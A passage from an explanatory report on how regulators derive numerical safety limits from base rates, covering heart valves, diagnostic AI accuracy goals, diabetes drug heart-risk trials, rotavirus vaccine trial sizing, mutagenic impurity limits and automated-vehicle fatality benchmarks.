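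FDA was slow to update the valve criteria. The international standard for heart valves adopted FDA's 1994 figures in 2005. Grunkemeier reports that FDA's 2010 draft guidance called for control data from the previous five years but also recommended the standard's 2005 table. In 2017 the agency was still comparing the Avalus valve with rates from the early 1990s.

A 2014 revision of the standard lowered all the criteria, set separate ones for the aortic and mitral positions, and dropped the categories for all bleeding and all leaks. But it also required weaker proof, because a valve's observed rate now only has to be below twice the criterion, without a confidence margin. At the old limit of 2.4 percent, this change would let a valve pass with 19 complications in 800 valve-years instead of about 12. The criterion would have to fall from 1.2 to 0.75 percent to keep the test as strict as before.

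*Considerations and recommendations for the introduction of objective performance criteria* (Head, Mylotte and colleagues, 2016) recommended pooled criteria for catheter-inserted valves only when a new generation of valve is used in high-risk patients. It recommended randomized trials for lower-risk patients, because doctors could not safely infer their results from those of the sicker patients who had received the first devices.

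### What the valve test caught and missed

In April 2023, Grunkemeier said that only one approved heart valve had left the market because of complications after surgery, and that it had never undergone the test. The valve, St. Jude Medical's Silzone, had a silver-coated sewing ring meant to prevent infection. FDA treated it as a change to an approved valve. A randomized trial that was to enroll 4,400 patients stopped early because too many of the new valves leaked, and by 2006 about 28,000 people were living with one, according to *Time-related risk of the St. Jude Silzone heart valve* (2006).

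Grunkemeier, Jin and Starr (2006), in *Prosthetic Heart Valves*, concluded from the trial's results that an 800-patient-year study would have been enough to reveal the leaks. They were defending a method that Grunkemeier had helped to create, and they knew what to look for. But their claim is credible because leakage was already one of the criteria. The test did not protect patients because FDA did not apply it.

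The Trifecta, another St. Jude Medical valve, shows a weakness in the test. FDA approved it in 2011. Its early results looked so good that Klautz and colleagues used them as a favorable comparison for the Avalus, noting that neither study had found any structural deterioration. In 2023, FDA warned that Trifecta valves appeared to wear out within five years more often than other tissue valves. Abbott, which had bought St. Jude Medical, stopped selling them in the United States on July 31, 2023 (FDA, *Abbott Trifecta Valves*, 2023).

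The valve criteria cover clots, bleeding, leaks and infection, but not deterioration. Adding deterioration to the list would not have been enough, because 800 valve-years can come from 800 patients followed for one year or from 160 followed for five. The one-year study would miss any valve that fails in its fifth year.

### Performance goals for diagnostic AI

Regulators usually set goals for diagnostic software's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first system to diagnose an eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. It checks photographs taken at a primary care clinic for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness.

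No earlier device did this job, so FDA had no predicate and no pooled rate. Before the results came in, the developers and FDA agreed on trial goals of 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity. The obvious human comparison was an eye doctor's examination. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists had detected between about a third and three quarters of the cases visible in specialist photographs. British screening programs had long aimed for at least 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. The 2018 goals fit between these precedents, but they look like a negotiated judgment rather than a calculation.

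Michael Abràmoff, the system's inventor, and colleagues tested it on 819 people with diabetes at ten clinics. It reached 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity. The sensitivity estimate exceeded the 85 percent goal, but its 95 percent confidence interval began at 81.8 percent, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity was above the goal, and the system would have failed the heart-valve test in its original form.

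If 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, a system that exactly meets the goals misses 30 of them and refers 140 patients without it to a specialist. At its measured rates, IDx-DR would miss about 26 and refer about 74 unnecessarily. Whether 26 misses are acceptable depends on what would happen without the software. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so they would otherwise get no diagnosis.

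IDx-DR then became a predicate. The FDA cleared later eye-screening systems, including EyeArt in 2020, through 510(k), so the goal negotiated for IDx-DR became part of the comparison for those systems.

FDA has not adopted a general accuracy figure for AI. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the agency asks manufacturers to justify their goals for the particular use, test on data the developers did not train on, and report confidence intervals and results for patient subgroups. In January 2026 it eased its policy on some software that gives doctors recommendations they can check for themselves, but software that analyzes medical images remains a device.

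The goal depends on what the doctor still does. Some software moves scans with a suspected stroke or hemorrhage to the top of a radiologist's list. Manufacturers of these products commonly aim to show that sensitivity and specificity are both above 80 percent, as they did for products cleared in 2025. Software that detects 90 of 100 positive scans meets the sensitivity goal because the confidence interval begins at about 82 percent, but 45 of 50 falls short because the interval begins at about 78 percent. An 80 percent goal would be lax for a system working alone, but here the radiologist still reads any scan the software misses in its normal turn. For software that helps a doctor interpret an image, manufacturers often run a study in which the same doctors read cases with and without it. The readings without the software provide the control group that a fixed goal lacks.

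FDA also lets manufacturers get advance approval for specified updates to an AI device, provided each new version passes agreed tests. If those tests allowed each update to lose one percentage point of sensitivity from the previous version, ten updates could lower sensitivity from 87 percent to 77. Testing every version against the original goal as well would prevent that.

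## Using rates from patients, earlier vaccines and related chemicals: drugs

The heart-valve criteria came from earlier patients, but a drug trial can measure its base rate in similar patients at the same time by giving half of them a placebo. Regulators still have to decide how much worse than placebo a drug may be and how rare a side effect the trial must be able to detect. For traces of chemicals that will not be tested in trials, they also have to take the base rate from related chemicals.

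### A limit on heart risk for diabetes drugs

FDA approves most diabetes drugs because they lower blood sugar, but heart disease is the leading cause of death in people with type 2 diabetes. By 2008 there were signs that some treatments made heart disease worse. A background paper by FDA (2018) lists the main signs. In trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups. A 2007 analysis of 42 trials linked rosiglitazone, a widely used drug, to 43 percent more heart attacks. In a trial called ACCORD, 257 patients died after doctors lowered their blood sugar aggressively, compared with 203 under standard treatment.

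In July 2008, most members of an FDA advisory committee thought it reasonable to require that trials rule out a risk more than 1.2 to 1.4 times that of the control group. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), published that December, set two limits. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was above 1.3, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. FDA added that an observed ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8.

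Yang, Stewart and colleagues (2015) explain the two numbers in *Type 2 diabetes mellitus development programs in the new regulatory environment*. Regulators had already used 1.3 for COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers, and companies could meet it. But requiring it before approval would have delayed new drugs considerably. The FDA accepted more uncertainty at first because lowering blood sugar relieves symptoms and protects small blood vessels.

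In the formula T = b × a / n, b is the rate in the control group and a is 1.3 or 1.8. None of the reasons for 1.3 is based on how much harm patients would accept, and the amount of extra harm it allows depends on who takes the drug. If 2 percent of untreated patients have a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death each year, a ratio of 1.3 allows six more events a year per 1,000 patients. If the rate is 0.5 percent, it allows one or two more.

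### Why the limits require 122 and 611 events

The precision of such a trial depends on how many events occur, not directly on how many patients enroll. Yung, Rufibach and colleagues (2024), in *6 choose 4*, set out the standard equations. With two groups of equal size, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The natural logarithm of the observed risk ratio has a standard error of about 2/√d, where d is the number of events in both groups together.
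2. For the upper end of the 95 percent interval to fall below the limit, the observed logarithm must be at least 1.96 standard errors below the logarithm of the limit.
3. If the drug has no effect, the true logarithm is 0. To give such a drug a 90 percent chance of passing, the planners need another 1.28 standard errors of room.
4. The logarithm of the limit must therefore equal 3.24 × 2/√d, which gives d = 42 / (ln limit)².

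| Limit on the risk ratio | Events needed | Highest observed ratio that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 |
| 1.4 | 372 | 1.14 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 |
| 1.2 | 1,265 | 1.07 |

The required number of events rises steeply as the limit approaches 1, which helps explain why FDA split the requirement in two. The strictest limit the committee suggested, 1.2, would have required ten times as many events as the limit FDA set for approval.

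Planners then calculate how many patients they need to produce the required number of events. In *Semaglutide and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, Marso, Bain and colleagues (2016) assumed that 1.98 percent of patients in their trial would have an event each year. Over an average of 2.1 years, 3,260 patients would have about 136 events, or 122 if a tenth of the information was lost to dropouts. Meeting the 1.3 limit required far larger trials. According to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a review of one drug class, the planners of a sitagliptin trial expected to need about 14,000 patients to reach 611 events.

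The equations also give the chance that a harmful drug passes. With 122 events, a drug that truly raised heart risk by 50 percent would have a 17 percent chance of meeting the 1.8 limit, and one that raised it by 30 percent would have a 44 percent chance. Both drugs would probably fail the second trial, but by then patients would have been taking them for years. Even with 611 events, a drug that raised the risk by 20 percent would have a one-in-six chance of meeting the 1.3 limit.

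Cancer researchers have since adapted FDA's method to check that new drugs do not shorten lives. Yung and colleagues describe its use on data from a lymphoma trial, with the same limit of 1.3 but only 178 deaths at the final analysis. The number is so much lower because the calculation assumes the drug reduces the death rate by 20 percent. A drug with no effect on survival would fail that test more than half the time. Anyone who borrows the 1.3 limit therefore also needs to check how much benefit the calculation assumed.

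### What the heart trials found

By 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the rule. FDA reported that none raised the risk of the main outcome, which combined cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, and that some lowered it. In the semaglutide trial, 108 patients on the drug had such an event, compared with 146 on placebo, a ratio of 0.74 (interval 0.58 to 0.95). For sitagliptin, the ratio was 0.98 (interval 0.88 to 1.09).

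The trials gave FDA far more evidence than the original applications had. FDA reviewers had counted 40 cardiovascular events in the application for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. The later trials recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621, respectively. With 18 events split evenly between two equal groups, the confidence interval would have reached 2.5. The larger trials also showed benefits that companies had not been required to prove. According to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*, the results led FDA to approve empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death.

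Some harms appeared outside the main outcome. More patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, and more on canagliflozin had amputations. Marso and colleagues found 76 percent more complications of diabetic eye disease with semaglutide. All three drugs would have passed a limit on heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, much as a valve that wore out early met the valve criteria. But small trials would probably have missed these harms.

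The concern that prompted the rule also weakened in 2013, when FDA lifted most of its restrictions on rosiglitazone after a reanalysis of a large trial did not confirm the higher risk of heart attacks.

In October 2018, FDA asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk, even without any warning sign. They voted 10 to 9 in favor, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). The committee could not agree on the limits of 1.8 and 1.3, but many members favored a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. A limit of 1.5 would have required about twice as many events as the 1.8 limit, but less than half as many as the 1.3 limit.

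FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 rule and proposed minimum amounts of testing instead. Late-stage trials should include at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug, with 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two. At least 1,200 patients should have kidney disease or heart disease or be over 65. FDA can still ask a company to rule out a specific degree of risk if there is reason for concern.

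FDA's main reason was that none of the trials had found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the eight drugs belonged to only three classes, and even if three in ten new diabetes drugs were harmful, eight in a row would be harmless about 6 percent of the time. FDA gave up less before approval than the withdrawal suggests, and the bigger loss is the automatic trial after approval. Before approval, if 1 percent of patients have an event each year and the control group is as large as the treated group, the new minimum would produce about 80 events. A harmless drug would then have about a 75 percent chance of meeting the old 1.8 limit.

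FDA issued the 2020 document as a draft, and the 2008 limits are no longer in force. Companies still run large heart trials, partly to prove benefits, and the comparison has become more demanding. *Transitioning to active controlled trials to evaluate cardiovascular safety and efficacy* describes a trial that compared tirzepatide not with a placebo but with dulaglutide, a drug already known to protect the heart. The trial's limit on the risk ratio was 1.05. By the formula above, an equally good drug would need about 17,700 events for a 90 percent chance of meeting it. Tirzepatide passed in 2025 with far fewer events because it did slightly better than dulaglutide. Its ratio was 0.92, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.01.

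### Sizing vaccine trials from a withdrawn vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in small children. The first licensed vaccine against it, RotaShield, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases after vaccination, and health officials advised them to stop using the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Early estimates of the added risk were as high as 1 in 2,500 infants, but later ones were around 1 in 10,000.

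Merck was already developing a replacement, RotaTeq, and GlaxoSmithKline was developing another, Rotarix. Their trials had to be large enough to reveal a problem like RotaShield's. By the statistical rule of three, a trial has to vaccinate about 30,000 infants to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes 1 in 10,000. A placebo group of the same size brings the total to 60,000. Merck's statisticians used simulations instead and arrived at a similar size, a minimum of 60,000 infants with the option of adding more if the results were unclear.

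Neither RotaTeq nor Rotarix showed an increase in bowel obstruction in its trial. Among about 68,000 infants in the RotaTeq trial, there were six cases within 42 days of a dose of vaccine and five after placebo. Among about 63,000 in the Rotarix trial, there were six cases within 31 days of a dose of vaccine and seven after placebo.

However, some infants develop intussusception without any vaccine, so proving an increase is much harder than seeing a case. If about 1 infant in 2,000 develops it each year, 30,000 unvaccinated infants would have about five cases during three 42-day periods. A vaccine with an added risk of 1 in 10,000 would raise that to eight, an increase that could still be due to chance. An added risk of 1 in 2,500 would add 12 cases, most of them in the two weeks after a dose, when fewer than one would normally occur. The trials could therefore rule out a risk as high as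 the early estimates for RotaShield, but not one as low as the later estimate. Merck's criterion was correspondingly loose. It required the upper end of the confidence interval for the risk ratio to be no higher than 10, and the upper end was 6.4.

The trials of the new vaccines also enrolled younger infants, who received their first dose at about 6 to 13 weeks. Many of the RotaShield cases followed a first dose at three months or later, when intussusception is more common even without a vaccine. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the schedule rather than the vaccine, so a country that gave the new vaccines to older infants could not rely on the trial results.

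After licensing, monitoring of millions of infants found the small risk that the trials had missed. US estimates of the added risk range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000 infants. To detect an excess of 1 in 50,000, a trial would need about a million infants in each group, even if it counted only cases in the week after a dose. The 60,000-infant trials were a sensible check for a risk as large as RotaShield's, but a risk this small could be measured only after mass vaccination began.

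Health officials kept recommending rotavirus vaccines because the benefits were much larger than the harms. Researchers attributed 96 cases of intussusception and 5 deaths a year in Mexico and Brazil combined to Rotarix, which prevented about 80,000 hospital admissions and 1,300 deaths from diarrhea.

The same comparison makes it doubtful that RotaShield's rate should have ruled it out everywhere. Rotavirus killed only a few dozen American children a year, but worldwide it killed roughly 1 child in 300 before the age of five. Where the risk was that high, a vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would have saved about 17 children in every 10,000 and caused one extra bowel obstruction. It was reasonable to stop using RotaShield in the United States, but poor countries, which did not get a replacement until years later, could have been justified in using it at the same rate of 1 in 10,000.

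### A cancer limit for untested impurities

Drugs contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacturing, and some of these can damage DNA and so might cause cancer. Testing each one for cancer in rodents would take years. ICH M7, a guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators agreed on in 2014, therefore sets a default limit of 1.5 micrograms a day for an impurity that causes mutations but has no cancer data. The limit corresponds to an added lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000. Toxicologists call such a default a threshold of toxicological concern. They derived it from chemicals already tested:

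1. They took several hundred known carcinogens from the Carcinogenic Potency Database, a collection of long-term animal experiments. For each one, the database gives the TD50, the daily dose that causes tumors in half of the animals that would otherwise have stayed free of them.
2. They assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose. Since 1 in 100,000 is one 50,000th of a half, the dose with that risk is TD50 / 50,000.
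3. They compared these doses across the chemicals and chose a limit low enough to keep the risk from most of them within the target. An analysis of 730 carcinogens in 2004 supported 0.15 micrograms a day for a risk of 1 in a million. Drug regulators accepted ten times that risk, and so ten times the dose.

Ethylene oxide, which manufacturers use to sterilize equipment, has a TD50 of 21.3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats. Dividing by 50,000 and multiplying by a body weight of 50 kilograms gives a limit of 21.3 micrograms a day, 14 times the default. The default for untested impurities is lower because they might be more potent than ethylene oxide. It is stricter than necessary for many impurities, since some chemicals that cause mutations in bacteria do not cause cancer in animals.

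A lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000, spread evenly over 70 years, is about 1 in 7 million a year. This is below the 1 in a million a year at which HSE usually stops pressing for reductions. More than one person in three develops cancer anyway, according to the guideline.

The guideline allows more of an impurity each day when patients take a drug for a shorter time. A lifetime at 1.5 micrograms a day adds up to about 38 milligrams. Spread over ten years, that total would be 10.5 micrograms a day, and the guideline allows 10. Spread over one month, it would be nearly 1,300 micrograms a day, but the guideline allows only 120, about a tenth as much, in case the same total does more damage when taken over a short time.

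When a drug has three or more such impurities, the guideline also limits their combined intake to 5 micrograms a day in long-term use. At that limit, the added lifetime risk is about 3 in 100,000, regardless of the number of impurities.

The default of 1.5 micrograms a day does not apply to three groups of chemicals: aflatoxin-like compounds, N-nitroso compounds (including nitrosamines) and alkyl-azoxy compounds. Many of these compounds are so potent that the default could carry a risk well above the target. The nitrosamine NDMA has a TD50 of about 0.096 milligrams per kilogram, which gives a limit of 0.096 micrograms, or 96 nanograms, a day. At the default, its estimated lifetime risk would be about 1 in 6,400.

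### Nitrosamines in common medicines

In July 2018, regulators announced that valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, contained NDMA. The contaminated ingredient came from a Chinese manufacturer that had changed its production process several years earlier. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the affected drug every day for four years, the drug would cause cancer in one of them.

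The straight-line method gives about the same answer. Four years at 20 micrograms a day, close to the amount in the worst tablets, averages 1.1 micrograms a day over a 70-year life. That is about 12 times the NDMA limit, which gives a risk of about 12 in 100,000, or 1 in 8,000.

The ICH M7 guideline had listed nitrosamines as a special concern four years earlier, and its method could be used to set a limit for NDMA. But manufacturers test for the impurities they expect, and neither the company nor the regulators had foreseen that the new process would create NDMA. Nobody was measuring it in valsartan, so a stricter limit would have made no difference.

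Once laboratories looked, they found nitrosamines in many other drugs. FDA had the heartburn drug ranitidine taken off the market in 2020 because NDMA could build up in it during storage. In 2022, the diabetes drug sitagliptin turned out to contain a nitrosamine that had no cancer data. FDA used the limit for a related nitrosamine, 37 nanograms a day, then temporarily allowed up to 246.7 nanograms to avoid a shortage. A lifetime at the higher level would raise the estimated cancer risk from 1 to almost 7 in 100,000, but FDA had to weigh this against the harm to patients who might suddenly lose the drug.

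Nitrosamines also proved too varied to treat as one group. In 2023, regulators began sorting untested ones into five categories, based on the parts of the molecule that affect how easily the body turns it into something that damages DNA. FDA's limits range from 26.5 nanograms a day for the category predicted to be most potent to 1,500 nanograms (1.5 micrograms) for the least potent. Some nitrosamines therefore now have the 1.5-microgram limit from which the guideline had originally excluded them. Regulators now use narrower reference classes, but they depend on chemists to predict potency correctly from structure.

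Studies of people who took contaminated valsartan have not settled whether the risk estimates were right. A Danish study of about 5,000 patients found no clear increase in cancer. A much larger French study found no overall increase, but exposed patients had 12 percent more liver cancer and 10 percent more melanoma. The researchers could not rule out that other differences between the groups explained these increases. An added risk of 1 in 8,000 would be too small to detect in the overall cancer rate, so finding no overall increase barely tests the estimate.

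### The argument over the straight line

The limit comes from extending a line from a dose that causes tumors in half the animals down to a dose 50,000 times smaller. Critics argue that cells repair most DNA damage at low doses, so the true risk may be zero below some threshold. Their best example is from 2007, when Roche recalled the HIV drug Viracept in Europe because a manufacturing fault had contaminated it with ethyl methanesulfonate, a well-known mutagen. Patients had received at most about 0.055 milligrams per kilogram a day. Mouse studies commissioned by Roche found no increase in mutations at doses up to about 25 milligrams per kilogram, some 450 times the patients' maximum.

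Defenders of the line reply that such experiments cannot detect an effect smaller than the natural variation in mutations. A large experiment also supports them. Richard Peto and colleagues gave 4,080 rats different doses of NDMA or a related nitrosamine in their drinking water and reported in 1991 that, at the lower doses, liver tumors rose in proportion to dose with no sign of a threshold. But the lowest dose was hundreds of times the present human limit, so the line remains an assumption below that dose.

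There is also a theoretical argument for a straight line. People already take in nitrosamines from cured meat, tobacco smoke and other sources, and many things damage their DNA. If an impurity adds to a process that already causes some cancers, even a small dose should cause a few more, roughly in proportion to the dose. The argument is weaker if cells completely repair the kind of damage the impurity causes.

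Another objection is that animal studies use doses high enough to kill cells. The surviving cells divide to replace them, and extra division can itself lead to tumors, so the high-dose results may exaggerate the risk at low doses. This is a serious problem for chemicals that do not damage DNA. ICH M7 partly avoids this problem by applying the default only to impurities that cause mutations, but cell death can still inflate the risk estimated from a mutagen's TD50.

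The line could also underestimate the risk for some people. Rats and mice may be less sensitive to a chemical than humans, and the calculation makes no separate allowance for children or for people whose cells repair DNA poorly. Supporters answer that the method takes the most sensitive animal result and assumes a lifetime of daily exposure. Those choices provide some margin of safety, but nobody can calculate how much.

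For an untested impurity, the straight line is a reasonable default because underestimating a carcinogen would do more harm than removing a little too much of a harmless chemical. The case for it is weaker when the limit would deprive patients of a drug they need. ICH M7 therefore lets companies use a higher limit if they have good evidence that the chemical has a threshold, such as the mouse studies of ethyl methanesulfonate.

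## Using human drivers as the yardstick: automated vehicles

Automated vehicles do a job that people already do, and police have recorded human drivers' fatal crashes for decades. A base rate is therefore easier to find than it was for reactors or untested impurities. But death rates differ severalfold between roads, cars and countries, so a regulator still must choose which human drivers to use as the yardstick.

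### One death in ten million hours

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the rules for approving vehicles that need no driver, such as shuttles in a fixed area and trucks that run between depots. It defines unreasonable risk as a risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote in Annex II gives an example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The footnote attributes the figure to EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

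The Commission did not include the calculation, but it can be roughly checked. About 20,000 people die on EU roads each year, and motor vehicles travel about 3.5 trillion kilometers, which gives 5.7 deaths per billion kilometers. At an average speed of 40 km/h, that is 2.3 deaths in ten million hours. The distance and speed are only estimates, but the average speed would have to be below 18 km/h to bring the rate down to one death in ten million hours. The example is therefore probably about twice as strict as the overall record of European traffic.

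French data give a more detailed picture. Lanaud (2022), in *Safety validation of automated road transport systems*, calculated death rates per kilometer for the French transport ministry, partly to help prepare the EU regulation. Lanaud did not convert them to hourly rates because average speeds were too uncertain. With assumed speeds, the conversion looks like this:

| Record | Deaths per billion km | Assumed speed | Deaths per ten million hours |
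|---|---|---|---|
| French motorways, 2012–2018 | 1.15 | 100 km/h | 1.2 |
| All EU roads (rough estimate) | 5.7 | 40 km/h | 2.3 |
| French national roads, 2012–2018 | 5.71 | 70 km/h | 4.0 |
| French urban buses outside the Paris region, 2012–2019 | 39.6 | 18 km/h | 7.1 |

Only the motorway rate is close to the Commission's example. The bus rate is high because it counts everyone killed in a crash involving a bus, including pedestrians and people in cars. A shuttle replacing a French city bus would have to be about seven times as safe as the bus to meet the example, although the regulation itself requires only that it be no more dangerous than the bus.

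An hourly limit also allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometer. A limit of one death per ten million hours allows 5.6 deaths per billion kilometers for a shuttle that averages 18 km/h, but only 1.25 for a truck that averages 80 km/h.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change Annex II, so the example criterion remains. The amendment mainly adds requirements for cars that park themselves, to prepare for allowing their sale in unlimited numbers. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in their path, a rule that would be unrealistic at motorway speed. Other driverless vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. If 1,500 shuttles each ran 12 hours a day and exactly met the example criterion, together they would cause about two deaths every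 three years.

The Commission's own research center has warned against relying on the number. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, point out that it doesn't account for how safely competent and careful people drive or what current technology can do, both of which manufacturers must consider where data exist. The average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. The researchers suggest that manufacturers could compensate by choosing a stricter limit, and that tightening it over time may be good practice.

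The figure is only an example. A manufacturer may count deaths per kilometer or per trip, and it chooses the human-driven service for the comparison, such as taxis for a robotaxi. If no comparable data exist, it may propose a limit based on expert judgment. This flexibility is sensible for vehicles as different as shuttles and trucks, but it lets manufacturers propose the standard they have to meet. The approval authority has to be able to tell when a manufacturer has chosen an unusually dangerous service for the comparison.

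### Separate limits for users, bystanders and society

Junietz and colleagues derived their limits for automated driving on German motorways openly enough for readers to check each step. For people who use the system, they combine two of the railway rules, GAMAB and MEM:

1. Human drivers on German motorways have about 1.525 fatal accidents per billion kilometers.
2. One twentieth of the minimum endogenous mortality is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person-year. Spread over 4,000 km of motorway driving a year, that is 0.625 per billion kilometers.
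3. The sum is 2.15 per billion kilometers.

Their limit therefore allows automated cars to be 41 percent more dangerous than human drivers. They justify the added risk by the technology's benefit to users. GAMAB alone would not allow it, and neither would the German government's ethics commission, which said in 2017 that automated driving should be licensed only if it promised to reduce harm.

Junietz and colleagues find it reassuring that their limit, 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, is close to Fritzsche's level for occupational risk, 1 × 10⁻⁵. But they also recommend cutting all of Fritzsche's figures to a quarter, and their limit is more than three times the reduced level of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

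For bystanders, Junietz and colleagues start from a risk of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, a quarter of Fritzsche's level for involuntary risk. A bystander's exposure grows with the share of cars that drive themselves, so the risk allowed per car must fall as that share rises. The bystanders' limit equals the users' limit when Germany has 1.625 million automated vehicles, about 3 percent of the total, and is stricter above that number.

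Society's limit depends on how much the accident rate normally varies from year to year. Between 2010 and 2016, the motorway rate had a standard deviation of 0.094 fatal accidents per billion kilometers around its downward trend, or about 23 accidents a year. Junietz and colleagues would let automated cars raise the overall rate by up to one standard deviation when they are first introduced. Once every car is automated, the rate would have to be three standard deviations below the trend. In their notation, with *f* for the trend, *σ* for the standard deviation and *µ* for the share of automated cars, the limit for automated cars is:

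f + σ(1 − µ)/µ − 3σ

The line above this result in the manuscript appears to have a sign error. It adds the three standard deviations, but the result and the text subtract them. The plus sign would allow a fully automated fleet to be 18 percent more dangerous than the trend instead of requiring it to be 18 percent safer.

The table shows how the three limits change, in fatal accidents per billion kilometers. It holds the human rate constant at 1.525, although Junietz and colleagues expect that rate to keep falling.

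| Share of automated cars | Users | Bystanders | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.15 | 6.25 | 10.5 |
| 3% | 2.15 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 2.15 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 2.15 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 2.15 | No bystanders left | 1.2 |

Society's limit is very loose at first because a few dangerous cars barely change the national death toll. But an increase too small to notice can still mean 23 more deaths a year, and this method would allow more extra deaths in a country whose death toll varies more from year to year.

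The bystanders' limit errs in the other direction. Suppose automated cars make up a quarter of traffic and have half the fatal accident rate of human drivers. They would exceed the limit threefold, even though bystanders would be safer than before. Junietz and colleagues deliberately left out this benefit because they expect bystanders to credit it only when the improvement is undeniable. That is a prediction about public opinion, so the limit is based more on what people will tolerate than on harm.

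### Which driver, on which road, in which car

Of the measured factors, the type of road makes the largest difference to the death rate. In France, national roads had five times the death rate of motorways. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports a similar ratio in Pennsylvania between the most dangerous type of road and the safest, the Turnpike. It also gives one death per 74 million miles for the United States and one per 192 million for Britain. An automated car that matched the average American driver would therefore have 2.6 times the death rate per mile of the average British driver.

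Narrowing the comparison to a single city can leave too few deaths to estimate a reliable rate. Lanaud examined buses in 30 French urban areas over eight years. Six areas had no deaths, while the highest rate was 106 deaths per billion kilometers. Requiring an automated bus to match the local record would set a limit of zero in those six areas, mostly because their buses had avoided deaths by chance or had not driven far. Lanaud instead used the average across all the areas, which was 29 deaths per billion kilometers.

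The rate also depends on the years chosen. The French bus rate was 39.6 for 2012 to 2019 but 25.9 for the last three of those years. Operators reported more than 2.5 times as many kilometers in 2019 as in 2017, while the number of accidents stayed about the same. Bus services rarely grow that fast, so more complete reporting may explain much of the drop in the rate.

Limiting the comparison to new cars only slightly reduces the measured safety advantage of automated vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo, an American robotaxi company. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Those figures imply that the newest cars had about 20 percent fewer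 injury claims than the average car.

Regulators often prefer to compare automated vehicles with a careful and competent driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping both use that standard. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same wording to the EU regulation, but the regulation's definition of unreasonable risk mentions only "a manually driven vehicle". The regulation mentions careful driving later, among the data that manufacturers must take into account.

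There are no statistics on the death rate of careful drivers, because police do not record how many kilometers people drive carefully. One partial solution is to leave out crashes that clearly involved bad driving. About 30 percent of American road deaths happen in crashes with a drunk driver, so excluding those crashes would make the limit roughly 30 percent stricter. Speeding and distraction are harder to exclude, since most drivers sometimes speed and get distracted.

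Another solution is to specify what a good driver would do in a particular situation. The EU regulation does this for a vehicle that cuts in 60 km/h slower than the automated one. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if it has more than 1.64 seconds before impact, which assumes that it starts braking after 0.1 seconds. A person who took a full second to react would need about 2.5 seconds, so the regulation requires more here than a careful human could do. Such tests don't require a base rate, but a vehicle could pass all of them and still crash in a situation nobody had thought to specify.

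The average driver's crash rate on the same type of road is the most practical starting point, because regulators can measure it. They can then lower that benchmark to reflect newer cars and sober drivers. Those adjustments are small compared with the fivefold error that can come from using crash rates for the wrong type of road.

### Objections to a single number

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue that even a perfect comparison of total deaths would be a poor basis for approving automated vehicles. They agree that the vehicles should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but they don't think that is enough.

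One of their objections is that an average can hide who is harmed. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. They also cite the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They want manufacturers to avoid shifting risk onto groups such as pedestrians, children or road workers.

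Comparing automated cars with the average can also make automation look responsible for safety gains that come from other features. Suppose automated cars have 10 percent fewer deaths, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same cars might be safer with a person at the wheel. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which an automation feature raised the adjusted crash rate by 11 percent, though cars using it still crashed less than the average American car.

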